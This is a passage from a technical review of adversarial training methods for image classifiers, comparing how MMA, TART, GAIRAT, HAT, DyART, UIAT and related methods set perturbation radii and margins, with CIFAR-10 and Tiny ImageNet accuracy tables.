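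Training at a fixed radius smaller than an image's margin raises a lower bound on the margin, which is still useful, but training at a larger radius raises only an upper bound. For the image with a margin of 4/255, training at a fixed radius of 8/255 lowers the loss at a point 8/255 away, where the network is already wrong. The loss at that point can fall while the boundary stays 4/255 from the image or even moves closer.

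Ding and colleagues looked for this effect by measuring the L2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After training with a fixed radius of 2.5, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05, although others had grown beyond 2.5. After MMA training with a cap of 3.0, 20.4% were below 0.05.

The method handles each correctly classified image in four steps:

1. Run PGD at the radius stored for the image.
2. Search along the direction of that perturbation for the point where the network's answer changes, by repeatedly halving the interval.
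3. Store the distance to this point as the new radius.
4. If the distance is below the cap, train on the boundary point and the clean image, with weights of two thirds and one third. Otherwise, train on the clean image only.

The clean image is included because, without it, the loss became so flat around each image that PGD had trouble finding the boundary. As in IAAT, misclassified images stay unperturbed.

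With a cap of 12/255, MMA trains the image at 4/255 at exactly that distance and the image at 10/255 at 10/255, and it leaves the image at 20/255 clean. As the boundary retreats, the radii grow towards 12/255. The cap also limits how far the boundary can move beyond what robustness requires, a problem that other researchers address with helper examples. In the CIFAR-10 results below, a combination of direct PGD attacks and perturbations borrowed from other networks measures robustness:

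| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 8/255 | 85.14 | 46.47 | 12.33 |
| Fixed, 16/255 | 68.86 | 46.09 | 22.73 |
| MMA, cap 12/255 | 88.59 | 43.42 | 11.45 |
| MMA, cap 20/255 | 86.56 | 46.89 | 16.55 |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.36 | 47.18 | 18.91 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 52.92 | 18.23 |

Doubling the fixed radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 16.3 points. Raising the MMA cap from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered it by only 4.2 points, because a cap allows large radii without requiring them for images whose decision boundary does not move. This low sensitivity to the cap is MMA's clearest advantage. At 8/255, though, MMA gains little over ordinary training and is well behind TRADES, which has about the same clean accuracy as MMA with the largest cap.

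Stronger attacks widened that gap. RobustBench lists the MMA network with 84.36% clean accuracy and 41.44% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost six points below the robust accuracy in the table. Its figure for TRADES is practically the same as the 52.92% that Ding and colleagues measured. Their attacks were therefore strong enough for TRADES but overestimated MMA's robustness, and a check with a gradient-free attack on 100 test images had not revealed this.

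### Choosing images by the direction of the perturbation

IAAT and MMA both set each image's radius by its distance from the network's decision boundary. TART, Yi and colleagues' method that leaves half of each batch clean, uses the direction of the perturbation. Photographs lie close to a curved surface in image space called the data manifold. A perturbation has a tangential part, which runs along this surface, and a part that leaves it. Yi and colleagues argue that perturbations that mostly leave the surface distort the decision boundary and so lower clean accuracy.

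Nobody knows the true surface for photographs, so they estimate it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it:

1. For each training image, vary one number in the list slightly, reconstruct the images and find the main direction in which they change. Repeat for every number. Together these directions approximate the surface near the image.
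2. During training, perturb each image at 8/255 and measure the length of the tangential part.
3. In each batch, keep the perturbation for the half of the images with the longest tangential parts. Give the other half a radius of zero.

Intermediate radii are possible, but they would require a new attack on each image. Because TART uses only zero or the full radius, it can reuse the perturbation it has already made, and training takes 1.24 times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

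On a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, the perturbations made an average angle of 74° with the estimated surface. At that angle, the part of a perturbation that runs along the surface is 28% of its length, so even the perturbations that TART keeps mostly point away from the surface.

Simulated data gives the clearest test because the surface is known exactly. Yi and colleagues placed four classes on a hemisphere in a 100-dimensional space and trained with a radius of 0.03. When they perturbed the quarter of the points with the longest tangential parts and left the quarter with the shortest unperturbed, clean accuracy averaged 95.3% and robust accuracy 63.1%. Swapping the two groups lowered these averages to 91.9% and 57.5%. Both setups perturbed the same number of points, so the difference came from which points were perturbed.

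TART and IAAT can treat the same image differently. A perturbation that turned a frog into a realistic deer would stay close to the surface, so TART would probably keep it at full size with the label "frog". IAAT would shrink the radius as soon as the network classified the image as a deer. TART's rule would be a strange choice if changed labels were the main cause of the lost accuracy.

### The case for more weight near the boundary

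*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* recommends the opposite. Its method, GAIRAT, keeps the radius at 8/255 for every image but gives images near the boundary more weight in the loss. The paper argues that a network should use its limited capacity where the boundary is still unsettled. As training proceeds, most images become hard to attack, and without reweighting they outweigh the few that an attack can still make the network misclassify.

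GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting κ, the number of points on the PGD path that the network still classifies correctly, out of a maximum of K. One of its weight functions is:

w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

With λ = 0, K = 10 and steps of 2/255, PGD reaches the boundary for the image at 4/255 after two steps, so κ = 2 and w is 0.998. It never reaches the boundary for the images at 10/255 and 20/255, so κ = 10 and w is 0.00005. In a batch of just these three images, GAIRAT would therefore give nearly all the weight to the image at 4/255, which is the one IAAT gives the smallest radius.

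With a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT seemed to raise robust accuracy by seven points while lowering clean accuracy by about one point, from 86.62% to 85.49%. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, then attacked a retrained copy using PGD, changed only by multiplying the network's class scores by ten before turning them into probabilities.

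| Attack at radius 0.031 | Ordinary adversarial training | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 46.73 | 53.76 |
| PGD, five restarts of 40 steps | 46.08 | 50.32 |
| PGD, 20 steps, scores × 10 | 52.61 | 43.89 |
| PGD, five restarts of 40 steps, scores × 10 | 49.96 | 43.27 |

The scaling made the attack weaker against the ordinary network and much stronger against GAIRAT. Taking the lowest figure for each, GAIRAT is 2.8 points less robust than ordinary training, not seven points more. (The scaled attacks on ordinary training used the network that Mądry and colleagues released, so the comparison is slightly uneven.)

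Hitaj and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which damaging perturbations exist but the gradient no longer guides the attack to them. One plausible mechanism is that a network trained with tiny weights on most images gives those images nearly equal class probabilities. The gradient then pushes towards all the wrong classes at once, and scaling the scores concentrates it on the most likely wrong class.

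*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) found the same weakness by running AutoAttack's four attacks separately. GAIRAT did much worse under three of them than under the one closest to ordinary PGD. The paper's own method, ARoW, also concentrates on the images that are easiest to attack, but its robustness was stable across all four attacks. So GAIRAT's failure seems to come from how it weights the loss and does not refute the general advice.

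Yi and colleagues also tested GAIRAT with AutoAttack, after training without random crops or flips. The reweighting made little difference in that setting: GAIRAT's accuracy under attack was 36.03%, compared with 35.89% for ordinary adversarial training, and clean accuracy was nearly identical.

### Perturbing boundary images less

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the dispute on CIFAR-10. They defined boundary images as those the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after some attack within 0.8/255. The baseline already left misclassified images unperturbed, which removes one of the doubts about IAAT. Cutting the perturbation on boundary images from 8/255 to 0.8/255 or to zero hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitably small perturbation raised clean accuracy. Cutting it on all the other images greatly reduced robustness.

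This counts against the claim that images near the boundary matter most for robustness. But 0.8/255 is a very narrow band. The image at 4/255 would fall outside it, so according to Wang and colleagues it would need the full perturbation, whereas IAAT would halve its radius. Their result supports smaller radii only for images that the network barely classifies correctly.

They used this finding to build a method called RAAT, which perturbs boundary images by 0.8/255 and the rest by the full radius. It also penalizes inconsistent predictions on differently cropped or flipped versions of an image. Their experiments with an L2 budget of 128/255 and those of Yi and colleagues with an L∞ budget show how much accuracy such methods lose under AutoAttack. Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class selection of small ImageNet pictures.

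| Method | Dataset | Norm | Clean: fixed → adaptive | AutoAttack: fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TART | CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 81.53 → 83.47 | 35.89 → 36.58 |
| TART | Tiny ImageNet | L∞ | 49.94 → 53.19 | 25.34 → 25.11 |
| RAAT | CIFAR-10 | L2 | 87.76 → 89.17 | 66.36 → 67.95 |
| RAAT | CIFAR-100 | L2 | 65.00 → 66.12 | 39.27 → 40.25 |
| RAAT | Tiny ImageNet | L2 | 59.36 → 61.20 | 40.90 → 42.63 |

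Clean accuracy rises with almost no loss of robustness at the fixed radius. The only loss, 0.23 points for TART on Tiny ImageNet, is close to the variation between runs.

It is less clear that the adaptive radius produced these gains. TART computes its surface directions before training, which rules out random crops and flips, and ordinary adversarial training overfits without them. Under AutoAttack, ordinary adversarial training reached only 35.89% in this setup, far below the 48.58% that even a small residual network reached in Addepalli and colleagues' experiments. Leaving an arbitrary half of each batch unperturbed might reduce some of that overfitting, but the CIFAR-10 results above don't include this control.

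RAAT's consistency penalty raises a similar doubt. An earlier method with a related penalty and a fixed radius reached 88.76% clean accuracy and 67.46% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. RAAT beat it by 0.4 and 0.5 points respectively, about as much as repeated runs differ. Wang and colleagues report that the smaller perturbations and the penalty each improve both measures, but judging by these figures, the smaller perturbations probably add less than a point of clean accuracy at this budget.

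## Decision boundaries pushed too far, and helper examples as a remedy

Adversarial training can move a decision boundary farther from an image than robustness requires. Helper examples limit this movement. They are extra training images placed beyond the adversarial ones and usually given a different label. In matched runs on CIFAR-10, training with helper examples gave 0.6 to 2.6 points more clean accuracy than TRADES, with similar or slightly higher robustness. The gain over ordinary PGD training was less than a point.

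### Margin along a direction

Methods that give each image its own radius treat the margin as one number, the distance to the nearest point of the boundary. An image also has a margin in every single direction. For a direction v of length 1 in the chosen norm, it is:

m(x, v) = min { t > 0 : the network's answer at x + t·v differs from its answer at x }

The overall margin is the smallest m(x, v) over all directions v. If this margin is larger than ε, the network withstands every attack of radius ε on a correctly classified image.

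A large margin is not necessarily excessive. Suppose that training at 8/255 leaves an image of a dog with a margin of 20/255 in some direction. Robustness at the training radius requires only 8/255. The extra 12/255 lowers clean accuracy if unseen images of cats lie there, because the network now classifies them as dogs, but it does no harm if that region contains only dogs or no images at all.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, shifted training images slightly and measured how the decision boundary responded, relating a dataset's features to the distance between its images and the boundary. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training increases the margin more than is warranted along certain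 adversarial directions, and they attribute the loss of accuracy to this increase.

Margins have to grow for a network to become robust, so growing margins and falling accuracy would appear together under nearly any explanation of the accuracy loss. Observing both therefore can't establish that one causes the other. An intervention that limits margin growth gives better evidence, so Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's training method matters more here than their diagnosis.

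*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) compares several adversarially trained networks and reports that a larger perturbation radius leaves more images with an excessive margin along an adversarial direction, especially images near the boundary. Perturbed versions of these images cross well over the boundary and land among ordinary images of another class. The paper offers this only as a possible reason for the lower clean accuracy.

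*Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) makes a similar claim that is easier to check. IMA's estimate of each training image's margin grows during training. Once the estimate exceeds the true margin, the boundary moves too far from the image. Accuracy on clean training images may then stay the same while accuracy on new images falls, and IMA's validation accuracy did decline gradually. The CIFAR-10 network that Yang and colleagues trained is also more accurate on training images than on test images. But ordinary overfitting would produce such a gap too, so the gap is weak evidence of excess margin.

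### Why training overshoots the radius

The loss keeps falling after the network's answer at the edge of the ball becomes correct, as the network grows more confident there. If the network is 90% confident in "dog" rather than "cat" at the edge, the log-odds there are ln 9, or about 2.2. The decision boundary is where the log-odds reach zero, so it lies 1.1 radii beyond the edge if they fall by 2 per radius of distance, and 0.55 radii beyond it if they fall by 4.

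For the decision boundary to sit exactly at the edge of the perturbation ball, the network's confidence would have to be only 50% there or drop abruptly just outside. Some overshoot is therefore normal when training a smooth network with this loss. The overshoot also grows with the budget if the network becomes smoother as the budget increases.

MMA training addresses this by capping each image's overall margin. The cap has no effect on an excessive margin in one direction if the margin in another direction keeps the overall margin small.

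### Helper-based adversarial training

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli call their method helper-based adversarial training (HAT). It needs a standard network, trained beforehand on clean images only and then left unchanged. Each image goes through four steps:

1. Use PGD to find a perturbation δ within the radius that changes the prediction of the network in training.
2. Classify x + δ with the standard network. Call its answer ŷ.
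3. Double the perturbation, and give the helper example x + 2δ the label ŷ.
4. Update the network on the clean image, the perturbed image and the helper together.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, the paper that proposed ARoW, writes out the loss. In the notation used for TRADES above, it is:

L(θ, x, y) + β · KL( f(x), f(x + δ) ) + γ · L(θ, x + 2δ, ŷ)

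Without the last term, this loss is TRADES. The middle term penalizes changes in the prediction within distance ε of the image, and the last term trains the network to predict ŷ on the helper, which is up to 2ε away. If ŷ is a different class from y, both terms can be small only if the decision boundary lies between the perturbed image and the helper.

At a budget of 8/255, a helper differs from the original image by up to 16/255 per pixel value. People will usually still see the original class, so the helper's label is wrong by human standards, and Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe these images as wrongly labelled. HAT deliberately gives up some robustness beyond the radius. Some other methods try to avoid teaching wrong labels on perturbed images, whereas HAT adds wrong labels outside the ball to undo an invariance that was never required.

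The helper's label is not always wrong. PGD computes the perturbation against the network in training, so it may not fool the standard network. If it doesn't, ŷ equals y, and the last term trains the network to predict the original label at x + 2δ, which pushes the boundary outward. Whether HAT penalizes a large margin around an image therefore depends on the standard network's prediction for that image after perturbation. *HALO* (2025), a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, describes the helper and its label by the same formula.

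### Where the boundary settles in one dimension

Consider an example on one line through image space, with a dog at position 0 and a cat at position 6, measured in perturbation radii. With a radius of 8/255, they are 48/255 apart, slightly closer than the nearest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes. The example assumes that the log-odds of "dog" fall by 2 per radius, so training can change only where they reach zero. It uses the weights from the ARoW paper's CIFAR-10 runs, β = 4 and γ = 0.25.

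Without helpers, the dog and the cat influence the boundary equally, so it settles at 3, halfway between them. Suppose the standard network's boundary is at 0.5, very close to the dog. The attack moves the dog to 1, which the standard network classifies as "cat", so the helper at 2 gets the label "cat". The attack moves the cat to 5, and its helper at 4 also gets the label "cat". Minimising the three-part loss for both images now puts the boundary at about 2.3. If the log-odds fall by 4 per radius instead, the boundary settles at about 1.9.

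The network classifies the dog correctly throughout its ball with or without helpers. Adding helpers corrects the prediction for an unseen cat at 2.5, which the network without them classified as a dog. It also makes the network misclassify an unseen dog at 2.5, so the helpers improve clean accuracy only if cats are more common than dogs in the region where the prediction changed.

This depends on the standard network classifying that stretch correctly. If its boundary were at 1.5, it would still classify the attacked dog as a dog. The helper at 2 would get the label "dog" and the helper at 4 "cat", and by symmetry the boundary would stay at 3.

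### Published results

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's code repository, *Helper-based Adversarial Training* (2022), lists results under L∞ budgets for four networks trained without extra images. All four are 18-layer residual networks, and the one for Tiny ImageNet is the pre-activation variant.

| Dataset and radius | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 84.90 | 49.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 12/255 | 79.30 | 33.47 |
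| SVHN, 8/255 | 93.08 | 52.83 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 8/255 | 52.60 | 18.14 |

Between 8/255 and 12/255, HAT's clean accuracy falls by 1.4 points per 1/255, about one point less than with PGD training in the eight-radius runs. At 12/255, its clean accuracy is eight points higher than the PGD network's in those runs, but its robust accuracy is more than six points lower. The attacks may not have been equally strong, which could explain some of the gap in robust accuracy, but HAT has not simply removed the effect of a larger budget.

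The repository also lists networks trained with additional data. On CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 128/255, a small residual network reached 90.57% clean and 76.07% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100 at an L∞ radius of 8/255, a small network reached 61.50% clean and 28.88% robust accuracy, and a 34-layer wide network reached 62.21% and 31.16%. These figures can't be compared with those of networks trained on the original images alone.

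### Re-runs with matched baselines

The ARoW paper gives the most useful independent comparison because it reports its own training runs of PGD, TRADES and HAT, all at 8/255. The table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and network | PGD | TRADES | HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.42 / 49.30 | 82.41 / 49.63 | 83.05 / 49.60 |
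| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34-10 | 87.02 / 53.98 | 85.86 / 54.31 | 86.98 / 54.63 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-34-10 | 62.20 / 28.66 | 62.23 / 29.07 | 60.42 / 29.42 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 92.75 / 47.66 | 91.62 / 51.06 | 91.72 / 51.67 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 92.25 / 87.19 | 91.92 / 88.19 | 92.10 / 87.93 |

On CIFAR-10, HAT has higher clean accuracy than TRADES with both networks and loses practically no robustness. On CIFAR-100, HAT loses 1.8 points of clean accuracy, although it was designed to improve it. The differences on SVHN and Fashion-MNIST are too small to interpret.

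HAT has less of an advantage over PGD training. On the wide CIFAR-10 network, PGD training matches HAT's clean accuracy, and HAT is 0.65 points more robust. If excess margin caused much of the clean accuracy loss in adversarial training generally, removing it should have raised HAT's clean accuracy clearly above that of PGD training too.

These runs may understate HAT's performance. On SVHN, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's own network beats the re-run by more than a point on both measures. On Tiny ImageNet, their network reaches 52.60% clean accuracy. With the same architecture and radius, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured 48.09% for PGD training and 46.68% for TRADES in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*. HAT's robust accuracy is also higher, by 1.7 and 1.4 points respectively. Training details usually differ between groups, but they probably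 don't explain all of a gap this large.

Weight averaging also affects HAT's clean-accuracy gain over TRADES. The ARoW runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 average the network's weights over the later epochs, which reduces overfitting to the training attack. On the wide CIFAR-10 network, HAT's gain was 2.05 points without averaging and 1.12 with it. Nearly half of the gain therefore disappeared when both methods used averaging, which is unrelated to margins along a direction.

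Extra images seem to help HAT more than TRADES. With a million generated images, replacing TRADES with HAT raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.46% to 86.09%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.22% to 55.44%. With 500,000 extra photographs instead, the switch raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points on the same network and 1.0 on a wide one, and raised robustness slightly on both. Both methods used the same activation function and weight averaging, but different values of β.

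In a class-by-class comparison on CIFAR-10, HAT raised overall clean accuracy from 85.69% to 86.74% but lowered clean accuracy on the worst class from 67.10% to 65.40%. Worst-class accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack also fell, from 27.10% to 24.20%. This seems similar to the one-dimensional example, where the cats gain space that the dogs lose. A developer who cares about the worst class might reasonably prefer TRADES.

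### The weight on the robustness penalty

HAT's gain over TRADES could come from a smaller weight on the robustness penalty. The ARoW paper sets this weight, β, to 6 for TRADES and 4 for HAT on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. A smaller β raises clean accuracy and lowers robustness even without helper examples, so the comparison changes both β and the use of helpers.

ARoW has a penalty similar to the one in TRADES, so its results allow a rough estimate of how much the penalty's weight matters. On ResNet-18, reducing ARoW's weight by a third, from 4.5 to 3, raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 points. If TRADES responds the same way, training it at β = 4 should give about 84.1% clean and 48.9% robust accuracy. HAT at β = 4 gave 83.05% and 49.60%.

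On this estimate, the helpers lowered clean accuracy on that network by about a point and restored the robustness lost to the smaller weight. This is strange for a method meant to pull the boundary closer, but I wouldn't rely on it heavily, since ARoW gives more weight to vulnerable images and may respond differently. A run of TRADES at β = 4 takes little compute, and any claim about HAT's effect on clean accuracy ought to include one.

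The ARoW paper plots clean accuracy against robust accuracy for TRADES and HAT at a range of weights. It uses the curves to argue that ARoW beats both at every weight, but makes no claim about whether HAT beats TRADES.

*Vanilla Feature Distillation for Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off in Adversarial Training* (2022) ran HAT and TRADES on ResNet-18 and found what looks much more like an ordinary trade-off. On CIFAR-10, HAT's clean accuracy was about three points higher than that of TRADES, but its accuracy under the three strongest attacks was 1.3, 3.7 and 8.3 points lower. Either these runs used a weaker robustness penalty, or HAT needs careful tuning to stay robust.

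The runs with extra images are the best evidence against this explanation. Clean and robust accuracy both rose in those runs (by 2.6 and 1.2 points with generated images), whereas a smaller weight alone should have lowered robustness. HAT can therefore do more than trade one kind of accuracy for the other, at least when there are plenty of training images.

### What the standard network contributes

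HAT also uses information that TRADES doesn't, because a standard network with higher clean accuracy labels the helper examples. Those labels may improve the result by conveying useful distinctions between classes, regardless of how the margins change.

Guidance from a standard network can raise clean accuracy without helper examples. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (2020) introduces LBGAT, which trains the robust network to match a standard network's class scores. On a 34-layer wide network, one version reached 88.22% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 3.3 points above TRADES, with robust accuracy 0.94 points higher. On CIFAR-100 it reached 70.03%, a gain of 13.5 points, with robust accuracy 2.08 points higher. These gains are larger than HAT's in the matched runs.

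HAT passes on much less of this knowledge. LBGAT copies a score for every class, while a helper carries a single label, for a perturbed image that the standard network usually misclassifies. The CIFAR-100 results suggest that this difference matters. A full set of scores contains more to learn when there are 100 classes, and LBGAT gained most on this dataset, while HAT lost clean accuracy on it in the ARoW paper's runs. If the standard network's knowledge were the main reason for HAT's success, HAT should have done best on CIFAR-100.

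In the feature-distillation study, adding LBGAT to HAT raised clean accuracy by about one more point and slightly improved accuracy under the three strongest attacks. Guiding HAT with the standard network's internal features raised clean accuracy by about four points and also improved robustness. The standard network evidently provided a lot of useful information beyond its labels for the helper examples.

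HAT also combines well with better data augmentation. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that adding DAJAT, its augmentation method, to HAT raised clean accuracy by about one point and robust accuracy by about two on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by three to five points and robust accuracy by about three. Better augmentation can thus recover much of the clean accuracy that a HAT network still lacks, without further changes to the helper examples.

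The cleanest test would keep the helpers but remove the information that comes from the standard network, for example by labelling each helper with a random wrong class. If clean accuracy still rose, the helpers' position would be responsible, and otherwise their labels would be. Moving the helpers from 2δ to 1.5δ or 3δ would be a second check, because excess margin should matter less as the helpers move away and the boundary has more room.

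### How the boundary moves during training

Excess margin suggests a boundary that keeps retreating from the training images. Xu and colleagues measured its movement and found something less uniform. They define the boundary's speed relative to an image as the rate at which the image's overall margin grows. Let φ be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, let x̂ be the boundary point nearest the image, and let θ′ be the rate at which training changes the weights. Then:

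speed = ∇θφ(x̂, θ) · θ′ / ‖∇xφ(x̂, θ)‖*

The numerator is how fast the update raises φ at the old boundary point, and the denominator is the dual norm of the gradient of φ with respect to the image. The same rise in φ therefore moves the boundary farther where φ is flatter. A positive speed means the image is becoming more robust.

They applied this to two partly trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10. The first had standard training, with 85% clean accuracy and no robustness, and the second had adversarial training, with 75% clean accuracy and 42% accuracy under PGD. The researchers gave each network one more step of adversarial training at 8/255 on a batch of training images and computed the speed for every correctly classified image. The boundary moved closer for 28.8% of the images with a margin below 8/255 on the first network and 29.4% on the second.

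So adversarial training reduced the margins of more than a quarter of the images in the same step that trained on them. This can happen because each update combines the gradients of a whole batch, and a change that increases one image's margin can reduce another's. The perturbation that PGD finds may also point away from the nearest part of the boundary.

This neither confirms nor refutes the diagnosis of Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli. The two percentages describe single steps and the nearest point of the boundary, for images whose margins are still too small. Excess margin concerns the finished network and specific directions in which the margin is already larger than needed. Both can be true of the same network, in which case training would make margins too large in some places and too small in others.

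Xu and colleagues built a method on their finding, called Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART). It adds to the clean loss a cost that is highest for the smallest margins and zero once a margin reaches 16/255. Among images with a margin below 4/255 on the standard network, it reduced the share that the boundary approached from 29.2% to 15.3%. Fully trained on CIFAR-10 with a 28-layer wide network, it gave these results under AutoAttack:

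| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.65 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 21.59 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 20.79 |

TRADES is 1 point more robust than PGD training at 8/255 and 5.5 points more robust at 16/255, but its clean accuracy is 2.7 points lower. TRADES apparently pushes the decision boundary much farther past the training radius, which may be why HAT improves on TRADES more than on PGD training.

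DyART complicates this explanation because it has practically the same clean accuracy as PGD training, even though it is nearly as robust as TRADES at 16/255 and so also leaves many images with margins far beyond 8/255. Margin beyond the radius therefore doesn't have to lower clean accuracy, and any loss must depend on which images have the extra margin and in which directions. Testing HAT networks at 16/255 would help show whether HAT works by removing excess margin. If it does, its robustness there should be clearly lower than that of a TRADES network with the same robustness at 8/255.

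## Later methods that relax the demand near the boundary

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the methods that followed HAT raise clean accuracy by 0.3 to 2.7 points over baselines in the same papers, while their accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 0.3 points lower to 1.4 points higher. Their designers agree that adversarial training handles images near the decision boundary badly, but disagree about why. Some methods shrink the perturbation for these images, while others keep it at full size and add a term to the loss.

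### Points from the attack's own path

HAT's helper example lies beyond the adversarial image and usually has a wrong label. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, use a point closer to the original image and give it the original label. While PGD searches for the adversarial image x + δ, they save the first point, b, on its path that the network misclassifies. If an image is 4/255 from the boundary, b lies just past that distance, while x + δ can be 8/255 away. Using b requires one extra forward pass.

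They combine this with temporal ensembling, a remedy for the loss of robustness that sets in when adversarial training runs too long. For each image, the method keeps a running average z of the network's predictions over the epochs, and it penalises predictions that depart from this average. The penalty starts near the first cut in the learning rate. With w for its weight, the loss is:

L(θ, x + δ, y) + w · ‖f(x + δ) − z(x)‖² + L(θ, b, y) + w · ‖f(b) − z(b)‖²

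On CIFAR-10, temporal ensembling alone left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 82.11% compared with 82.03% for PGD training, but raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.04% to 49.99%. Adding the boundary points raised clean accuracy to 83.99% and hardly affected robustness. The gain in clean accuracy from these points was larger on CIFAR-100, from 56.60% to 62.50%, when training also perturbed the network's weights to raise the loss on images it already fitted well. In that setting, adding the points lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by half a point.

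Because b has the original label, training on it pushes the boundary away from the image, whereas a HAT helper with another label pulls the boundary closer. Clean accuracy can therefore rise by two points or more without any term that reduces margins. A simpler explanation for the gain is that b is an easier training image than x + δ. Hameed and Buesser tried using the clean image instead of b. This also raised clean accuracy, but it reduced robustness more than b did.

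### Images moved away from the boundary

*The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, by Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, corrects a weakness of TRADES, which pulls the network's prediction on a perturbed image towards its prediction on the clean one. If the network misclassifies a clean image of a frog as a deer, TRADES pulls the prediction on the perturbed image towards "deer" as well. The paper instead takes the target from an inverse adversarial example, an image perturbed to lower the network's loss, because the network is more likely to classify that image correctly.

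Their method, universal inverse adversarial training (UIAT), keeps one perturbation u for each class, limited to 4/255. Each update works as follows:

1. Find the adversarial image x + δ with PGD at 8/255.
2. Add the class's perturbation to get the inverse example x + u.
3. Change u by one signed gradient step that lowers L(θ, x + u, y) + ‖F(x + u) − F(x)‖₁ − ‖F(x + u) − F(x + δ)‖₁, where F gives the network's last internal features.
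4. Update the network on L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · KL( p, f(x + δ) ), with λ = 3.5. The target p is the prediction on the inverse example and, later in training, a running average that gives 90% of the weight to earlier epochs.

UIAT usually makes the target more confident in the original class, so it does not relax the demand in the obvious sense, as OA-AT does by softening the target for difficult perturbed images. UIAT still reached 85.01% clean accuracy and 49.11% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 83.80% and 47.68% for PGD training.

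In the ablation, most of the clean-accuracy gain came from sharing one perturbation across a class. Clean accuracy was 83.97%, about the same as with PGD training, when each image had its own inverse example and the feature terms and running average were left out. Sharing the perturbation raised it to 85.19% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.33% to 47.63%. Adding the feature terms and the running average then restored the robustness. A shared perturbation fits each image less closely, so it may work better partly because its targets are less extreme.

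Dong and colleagues also attacked UIAT and TRADES networks at radii beyond the 8/255 used in training. UIAT was more robust up to 8/255, but TRADES was more robust at larger radii. This result is consistent with UIAT leaving less unnecessary margin, but it doesn't establish that the smaller margins caused the higher clean accuracy.

The advantage in clean accuracy disappears at larger budgets. The table lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, for an 18-layer residual network trained and tested at the same radius.

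| Radius | TRADES | HAT | UIAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 82.45 / 48.88 | 84.86 / 48.85 | 85.01 / 49.11 |
| 10/255 | 82.28 / 38.55 | 81.94 / 40.12 | 82.79 / 40.61 |
| 12/255 | 79.37 / 31.84 | 79.43 / 33.28 | 79.50 / 34.32 |
| 16/255 | 74.89 / 18.70 | 74.45 / 19.42 | 74.29 / 21.82 |

At 8/255, UIAT has 2.6 points more clean accuracy than TRADES and about the same robustness. At 16/255, it has 0.6 points less clean accuracy and 3.1 points more robustness. If excess margin grows with the budget, removing it should help clean accuracy more at larger radii, but the gain disappears at 16/255. However, λ controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, so a smaller λ at that radius might have turned some of the extra robustness into clean accuracy.

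Zhou, Yang and Wu, in *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training*, let each image move in either direction. An anti-adversary x + a is their name for an image perturbed to lower the loss. For each image, the loss is:

α · [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · D( f(x), f(x + δ) ) ] + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + a, y)

D measures how much the prediction changes. A small second network sets α from six properties of the image, including its loss, its margin and the size of its class. To train this network, the method makes a trial update of the classifier, measures the loss on a small set of correctly labelled images, and adjusts the second network to reduce that loss. The radius also varies between images. In one version, it is 8/255 times the sum of 0.9 and an average of two normalised gradient lengths, weighted by α and 1 − α. Further constraints limit how far any class's error can exceed the average.

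Their theory explains why the direction matters. For two Gaussian classes on a line, with means at −η and η, ordinary adversarial training moves each class towards the other by ε. If the class at −η moves away from the boundary instead, both classes shift by −ε and stay the same distance apart. The best boundary shifts with them, which gives more space to the class at η. This can help a class that does poorly under adversarial training, but moving the boundary away from where clean error is lowest can only lower overall clean accuracy.

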